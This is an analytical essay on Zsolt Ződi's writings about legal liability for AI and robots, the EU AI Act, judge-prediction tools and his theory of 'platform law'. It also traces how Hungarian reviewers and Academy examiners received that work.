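Pusztahelyi (2019), in *Liability for Intelligent Robots from the Viewpoint of the Strict Liability Rule*, argues that Hungarian courts can already deal with much of the damage that AI causes by treating its use as a dangerous activity. Under section 6:535 of the Code, anyone who pursues such an activity is liable for the resulting damage, even without fault, unless they prove that it had an unavoidable cause outside the activity. The Code leaves it mostly to judges to decide which activities are dangerous. They consider, among other things, whether a slight abnormality in normal use could cause disproportionate damage. Over time they have lowered the degree of danger required, and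 they have even applied the rule to malfunctioning medical devices.

If a driverless car runs over a pedestrian because of a software error, the pedestrian does not have to prove that anyone was careless, because operating a motor vehicle counts as a dangerous activity. The operator can't avoid liability by blaming the software or a lost network connection, because both fall within that activity.

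The rule fits other cases less well. Courts understand danger as a risk of significant material harm, so the rule would do little for a client whose robo-adviser loses their money. When two vehicles collide, the driver at fault pays first. Pusztahelyi points out that human drivers often run into the back of autonomous cars because the cars react so quickly. The human would then bear the whole cost, because a car cannot be at fault.

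It is also unclear who the operator is. Under the Code, it is the person on whose behalf the activity takes place, which would usually be the user. But the user of a fully automated car may do little more than switch it on, while the manufacturer can manage the risks but is far from the accident. Pusztahelyi favours a shift towards the manufacturer, and expects the rule to lose its potential once general AI reaches consumers. The EU has since strengthened the manufacturer's liability through its revised product liability directive of 2024, which expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

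In Győr, Ződi discussed the same problem in terms of robot personality. He described a program designed to maximise profit from online trading, which soon began dealing in drugs. The program could not be a defendant, so it was unclear whom to punish. Older machines gave a fixed output for a fixed input, but robots appear to make their own decisions, and according to Pődör's summary they are starting to accumulate rights and duties. Treating them as sui generis entities might resolve this question. Ződi cited the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who found a model in Roman law. A Roman slave who engaged in trade paid for losses from a separate fund, the *peculium*, so that they did not pass to the owner.

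Pagallo's comparison weakens the case for robot personality, because the fund worked even though a Roman slave was property. The fund also protects the owner better than the victim. If a robot with a fund of €10,000 causes €50,000 of damage, the victim is €40,000 short, whereas under the Hungarian rule the operator owes the full amount. Compulsory insurance would help, and the European Parliament proposed it for robots in 2017, together with an official register. Pődör's summary adds in brackets that the rules on dangerous operations and product liability will be enough for a time, though this may be Pődör's own comment rather than Ződi's.

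For physical damage, then, robots seem to belong with "media" and "intermediary" among the categories that fit after heavy reinterpretation. Lawyers had two metaphors for robots, the slave and the dangerous machine. The dangerous machine metaphor goes back to steam engines and the first automobiles, and Hungarian scholars continued to use it. Stefán (2022), in *A mesterségesintelligencia-rendszerek felelősségi kérdései az uniós dokumentumok és a magyar szabályozás tükrében*, also examines AI damage under the rule on dangerous activities.

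### One AI Act, many sectors

Ződi expected sectoral rules because the existing rules were in the wrong place, data protection law, and because each field has its own risks. For autonomous vehicles he listed the documentation of accidents, compensation and compulsory insurance, data security, and standards for communication between machines. In medicine he was concerned with misdiagnosis, a duty to share knowledge, and the allocation of scarce resources. He thought general principles might work best for automated decisions within the legal system. He wanted human review of these decisions to always be available, but on the next line he asked "Always?"

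The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, five years after the talk, so the comparison with it is not Ződi's own. The Act is a single regulation for artificial intelligence in all fields, which appears to refute his forecast. It takes effect in stages, and by late 2026 its bans on certain practices and its duties for general-purpose models were in force. But most of the heavier duties apply to particular uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Self-driving cars remain largely under the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval. Investment advice is not on the list of high-risk uses, so robo-advisers still fall mainly under financial law.

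General-purpose models fit the forecast less well. The same language model may now summarise both a patient's file and a contract, whereas in 2019 it was natural to think of medical and legal AI as different machines. A regulator for hospitals or law firms is badly placed to supervise the model itself, so common rules make more sense here than Ződi allowed.

### Predicting judges

Gyetván picks out two American projects from the sixth chapter, Ravel and Lex Machina, which analyse large numbers of cases. Ződi explains (p. 232) that Ravel's tool for studying judges finds the cases, courts and other judges that a judge considers most persuasive, and the rules and phrases the judge usually cites. For example, a lawyer who learns that a judge nearly always quotes the same two precedents on late delivery can build the argument around them. Gyetván adds that such tools take forum shopping, the search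 for the most favourable court, to a new level.

These tools work from a judge's habits and do not have to apply the law themselves, so they are more modest than the automatic judge, an older idea that Ződi discussed in Győr. Its supporters planned to turn the facts into parameters and the statutes into decision trees, match the two, and generate the text of the court's reasoning. All such experiments failed. Among the reasons he gave were that the facts of a case are not simply given to the court, and that anyone who has broken them down into parameters has already solved the case.

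Predicting how judges will rule can also entrench their habits, because a judge who hears only arguments tailored to those habits has little reason to change them. In 2019 France made it an offence to use judges' identities to analyse or predict their decisions.

The chapter also covers legal scholarship, by which Ződi means theoretical and sociological work and not the interpretation of doctrine, as Bartóki-Gönczy explains. Ződi asks what new subjects and methods scholars might gain. The reviewers do not name the methods, but analysing large collections of judgments is an obvious candidate, and Ződi had already published a study in 2014 of how Hungarian courts cite earlier cases.

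Ződi was more specific in the later *Bevezetés*, where he concludes that legal technology threatens only some legal work, mainly work on "ex ante" law. Ex ante rules, such as product safety standards, set out in advance how people should behave in order to reduce risks. They often contain measurable quantities, so programmers can turn them into code fairly easily. "Ex post" law is used to judge what someone has already done, as in a criminal trial.

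In 2025 Ződi applied this distinction to chatbots. He accepts their use for drafting, summarising and sorting documents, suggesting first ideas, and explaining the law to people who have no access to a lawyer. But he would not use them for decisions that involve moral judgment, even if they stopped making mistakes. He argues that they have no free will, that they process language as statistical data without belonging to a community that speaks it, and that they lack the authority that makes people accept a court's judgment.

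Part of Ződi's argument depends on what machines can do. He thinks it quite improbable that they will ever decide confidently between opposing arguments, but models have improved so fast that such predictions are a weak basis for a rule. His point about authority is stronger. Someone who loses a lawsuit has to live with the result, and a correct answer from a machine isn't enough to make them accept it. Ződi concedes that people may one day accept a machine's rulings unconditionally, but considers this very unlikely in the short run.

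## How Hungarian scholars received the book, and how Ződi's view changed

Ződi's institute launched *Platformok, robotok és a jog* with a roundtable in Budapest on 14 November 2018. The English invitation, the HAS Centre for Social Sciences' *A közösségi média jogi oldala* (2018), was for a discussion of "the legal side of social media", which is only a small part of the book. The Hungarian programme, *Platformok, robotok és a jog*, used the book's title.

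Three people discussed the book with Ződi: Viktor Lőrincz, a junior researcher at the same institute; Bence Ságvári, from its sister institute for sociology; and Iván Székely, who taught at two Budapest universities. The institute's director, Fruzsina Gárdos-Orosz, chaired. The announcements list the speakers but not their opinions. The first written response was a review in the journal *In Medias Res* a month later.

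The reviewer, Bartóki-Gönczy, calls the project brave, since a book on such technology stays current for only weeks and demands computing knowledge that many lawyers lack. He thinks it succeeds, finds it readable and even entertaining, and credits Ződi with a pioneering attempt to fit countless new services into one coherent system. He says the system may be open to dispute but doesn't specify which part. He also mentions that Ződi's choice of problems admittedly reflects personal taste, and that some of the claims about Facebook and Google don't hold for every horizontal platform. He excuses the latter because one book can't treat every platform in detail.

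Gyetván, then a doctoral student at Eötvös Loránd University (ELTE), reviewed the book for *Pro Futuro* in 2021. Her complaints are more specific, but she is lenient about most of them. She excuses the thin treatment of how states handle personal data because the book is about the challenges of technology. She thinks the questions left open in the difficult chapter on artificial intelligence give readers room for their own thoughts. She also finds the part on EU policy mostly descriptive, and she does not excuse this. She likes that Ződi defines terms early in each chapter, since different organisations use the same words in different senses.

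The two favourable reviews are decent evidence that the book is clear and wide-ranging, but weak evidence for its thesis, which neither reviewer tests. Testing it would mean examining a regulatory failure to see whether a bad metaphor caused it or something else did, such as a shortage of staff at the authority. The reviewers also disagree about the book's best idea. Bartóki-Gönczy recommends the three groups of cases as a basis for organising internet law, while Gyetván prefers the division into horizontal and vertical platforms.

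Other scholars can also use parts of the book without taking a position on its thesis. For example, Joó quotes Ződi's definition of a platform in a 2024 study of the giant platforms, and that definition doesn't depend on Ződi's argument about metaphors.

Ződi seems to have moved away from the division that Gyetván admired. In his summary of his 2023 book, *Platformjog*, he compares several ways of classifying platforms and concludes that their business models rely on three sources of money: flat fees, charges per transaction, and advertising. He now uses "horizontal" to describe laws that cover platforms in general, such as the Digital Services Act. Amazon, which was hard to place in 2018, fits the new scheme better because it earns money in all three ways and a lawyer can examine each separately.

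### From metaphor to coordination

*Platformjog* ("Platform Law") leaves out robots and touches on artificial intelligence and big data only where they concern platforms. Ződi recalls the importance of narratives and metaphors in the first chapter and sets out a new theory of what a platform is in the second.

He takes its framework from the Hungarian economist János Kornai, known for his analysis of socialist economies. Ződi (2024), in *A Legal Theory of Platform Law*, describes a coordination mechanism as an order that allocates resources and channels what people do. Kornai's main types are the market, steered by prices; bureaucracy, steered by rules and orders; and "ethical coordination", steered by affection or a sense of belonging. Someone who needs a room for a week might pay a landlord the going price, apply to an office that assigns rooms by rule, or ask to sleep on a friend's sofa.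 On an accommodation platform, software uses data about travellers and hosts to decide which rooms the traveller sees and in what order.

Ződi argues that platforms imitate or displace the older mechanisms. A marketplace platform appears to let supply meet demand, but the company shapes the supply and influences the demand by watching its customers, so the "invisible hand" is quite visible. Social platforms live on ethical coordination like parasites, offering substitutes for love and care to capture attention, which they then sell. He thinks platforms can replace bureaucracy altogether, because software processes unlimited information and never tires.

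The claim about bureaucracy is the least convincing. Ződi writes that algorithms are entirely predictable, but in 2019 he had warned that even the programmers of self-training systems cannot foresee the results.

His legal argument starts from the way mechanisms fail when nobody corrects them. Markets drift towards monopoly and crisis, while bureaucracies expand and abuse their power. Lawmakers developed competition and consumer law to deal with markets, and constitutional and administrative law to restrain officials. Platforms have their own failing, "platform power", which leaves users extremely vulnerable to the company's decisions. For instance, a seller who depends on one marketplace can lose their income overnight if the company closes their account. Legislators had no ready-made remedy for platform power and are now building one from the closest existing models.

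For Ződi, the ultimate justification for the new rules is user protection. He divides its tools into five areas: illegal content, the compulsory terms of user contracts, the protection of accounts and of speech online, the transparency of algorithms, and complaints. For the seller, this means a right to know why the account was closed and somewhere to complain.

In the 2018 book, Ződi attributed the problem mainly to the concepts that lawyers applied to platforms. In his later theory, platforms tend to become harmful by themselves, and would do so even if lawyers described them perfectly. This answers part of the sceptic's objection to the older thesis, since Ződi can now account for power as well as language. He hasn't dropped the older idea, though. In 2018 he argued that the old narratives were in crisis, and in the summary of the later theory he proposes a replacement, recommending the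 coordination theory as a very good "narrative framework" for understanding risks and legal problems.

Critics of *Platformjog* were judging this theory, so their verdicts do not apply to the earlier book. Kinga Kálmán (2023), in *Ződi Zsolt: Platformjog*, reads the later book as a kind of continuation of the 2018 monograph. She values Ződi's decision to start from the nature of platforms instead of the dogmas of an existing branch of law, and thinks it is now hard for anyone in Hungary to write on the subject without responding to him. But she finds that the book lacks an account of his method, and that he compares the United States with the EU without properly explaining why he chose them over China or South America. She also wishes he had judged the new rules by his own theory more often, a complaint similar to Gyetván's about the EU policy section of the 2018 book.

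### A field of its own?

*Platformjog* also served as Ződi's thesis for the title of Doctor of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, which the Academy gives to established researchers who already hold a doctorate. According to the repository record of *Platformjog. Elméletek és hatályos szabályok* (Ződi, 2024), the public debate took place on 27 October 2025 and the title was awarded on 12 December. The examiners were Csongor Herke, who teaches procedural law in Pécs, the legal historian Barna Mezey, and the copyright scholar Péter Mezei. Ződi's reply of August 2025, *Válasz a bírálatokra*, quotes or paraphrases Mezey's and Mezei's main objections.

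Mezey asked whether "platform law" had advanced beyond Easterbrook's law of the horse. Ződi admits that he had read neither Easterbrook's talk nor Lawrence Lessig's long answer to it before the examiner raised the point. His simpler defence is that rules aimed expressly at platforms now run to several thousand pages, which is not true of horses. But the volume of these rules doesn't show that they belong together.

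His other defence is better. He repeats Lessig's argument that code is the main way to steer behaviour online, so virtual space works differently from physical space. He then accepts Easterbrook's view that a legal field needs a doctrine behind it, and argues that platform regulation has developed one. Courts have decided few cases so far, but the same legal devices recur across media, competition and labour law.

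If one platform deletes a user's post, another suspends a shop and a third closes a courier's account, EU rules give all three people a statement of reasons and a way to contest the decision. A lawyer who has handled the first case therefore knows something useful about the other two. Easterbrook thought a collection of cases about horses could not provide this kind of transferable knowledge. A sceptic can still answer that reasons and appeals are old tools of administrative law. Ződi partly agrees, calling many of the new devices "platformised" mutants of consumer and fundamental rights protection.

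Ződi's later view is also in some tension with the 2018 book, where he gave up computer law as a separate field because computers had spread into every part of life. By 2024 he was writing that platforms, too, can be present in almost every sphere. He answers that platform law always has two sides. Rules for a work platform, for example, must deal with rest periods, as labour law does, and also with the effects of data collection and algorithmic control, which are strong enough to show up in every sector. To reconcile the two positions, he would have to argue that computers as such never produced a comparable set of shared legal problems.

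Herke, in *Vélemény* (2025), accepts platform law as an independent field and counts this among the book's greatest merits. He considers the ninth chapter, on the characteristics of the new law, the best. His criticisms are about coverage:

- Free speech and fundamental rights get less space than economic regulation, although many disputes about platforms turn on them.
- Ződi stresses rules that prevent harm in advance and says less about enforcement in court afterwards.
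- He admits that labour law fits platform work badly, but offers no clear solution.
- China, India and Brazil receive little attention.
- He does not go deeply enough into intermediate forms of liability, such as proportionate liability or partial immunity.

The criticism about liability is the most serious, because the failure of the host's conditional exemption helped prompt the inquiry. In his reply, Ződi explains that free speech is such a broad subject that he hardly wanted to begin on it.

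Ződi admits that he chose the name "platform law" partly to provoke, and he mentions an article by Tamás Klein in the journal *Jogtudományi Közlöny* among the reactions. He now thinks he went a little too far. He says almost the same text could have appeared without the dispute under the title "The Regulation of Platforms", but later in the reply he remarks that this title would have obliged him to cover tax and environmental rules as well. The Academy still gave the disputed claim a prominent place in its description of the thesis, which the Institute of the Information Society (2026) summarised when it announced the award. According to that description, platforms no longer fit into the traditional branches of law, and platform law can count as a new one.

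### Control and ordinary business

Péter Mezei objected that the book treats platforms as a control mechanism and neglects the fact that they are profit-making companies. Ződi largely agrees. He concedes that his account makes platforms look like organisations with an agenda for influencing society, which he does not believe they are. In his view, they developed ways to watch and steer people because their business model requires it. They are also employers and taxpayers, and their data centres have to meet environmental rules.

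He had been clearer about this in the 2019 paper on robot laws, where he wrote that platforms' main goal was still profit, whatever they say. The coordination theory seems to have led him to emphasize this less.

Ződi also grants that billions of Google searches, and most of the time people spend on Facebook, involve no manipulation and often no surveillance. This concedes more than he suggests. If most use is innocent, we need to know how much demand platforms manipulate before we can assess the claim that they merely imitate a market with manipulated demand. A person who searches for a plumber and rings the first one on the list may have got what they wanted. The business model can depend on control, as Ződi insists, even if control explains only part of what happens on the site.

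### Do platforms rival states?

Barna Mezey's most emphatic criticism was that Ződi sees the relationship between platforms and the state too favourably and gives too few reasons for thinking that platforms pose no danger to the state.

Six years earlier Ződi had been much more worried. In the 2019 paper he wrote that big platforms have virtual borders, inhabitants and power over those inhabitants, and therefore "the main characteristics of a nation-state". He found this frightening. Facebook's house rules had their own definitions of terrorism and defamation, platforms were negotiating with governments like sovereigns, and Facebook had just announced a currency called Libra. But he also wrote that "we cannot yet state that platforms are new nation-states".

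By 2024 Ződi was calling it absurd to demand that governments nationalise platforms because they threaten nation-states. In the 2025 reply he denies that platforms really compete with the state, since they have no money, army, police, schools or health service of their own. They do settle disputes between buyers and sellers, limit speech and enforce some rules of work, but he regards these functions as fragmentary and weak. In his view they matter only in virtual space, and he does not expect life ever to move there completely.

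Ződi's view changed partly because Facebook's currency project, one of his strongest pieces of evidence in 2019, ended in 2022 without issuing a coin. But he also applied a different standard. In 2019 he asked whether platforms had borders, a population and power over it, and by that test they still look rather like states. His question in 2025 was whether they could do what a government does, which hardly any company could.

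Ződi concedes to Mezey that his original argument, that a platform can't send a policeman to anyone's house, did not go deep enough. He adds the example of the pandemic, when states closed borders, made rules and organised vaccination, while platforms supplied the infrastructure for lessons and meetings. He sees this as a fairly peaceful division of labour and as proof that states are irreplaceable in a crisis.

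The example also supports Mezey. A government whose schools depend on a company's software has to consider that company's wishes, even though the company has no police. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week over a bill that would make platforms pay publishers, and the government amended the bill. Facebook could put pressure on the Australian parliament without replacing the state. Ződi's reply is convincing against the idea that platforms will replace states, but much less convincing against the worry that platforms can constrain them.

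He separates all this from another of his proposals, that states should become more like platforms. By this he means services that warn people when their vehicle registration is about to expire, or that issue every necessary certificate after an event such as a birth, rather than a state-run Facebook. To provide them, the state would profile its citizens and collect data on their behaviour, subject to safeguards. Ződi admits that a government could use the same system for manipulation and tyranny, and that he had not discussed these dangers in the book. He believes legal and technical guarantees can prevent this, though he does not specify them in his reply. He also thinks governments may have little choice, because people who arrange everything else on their phones will expect such services.
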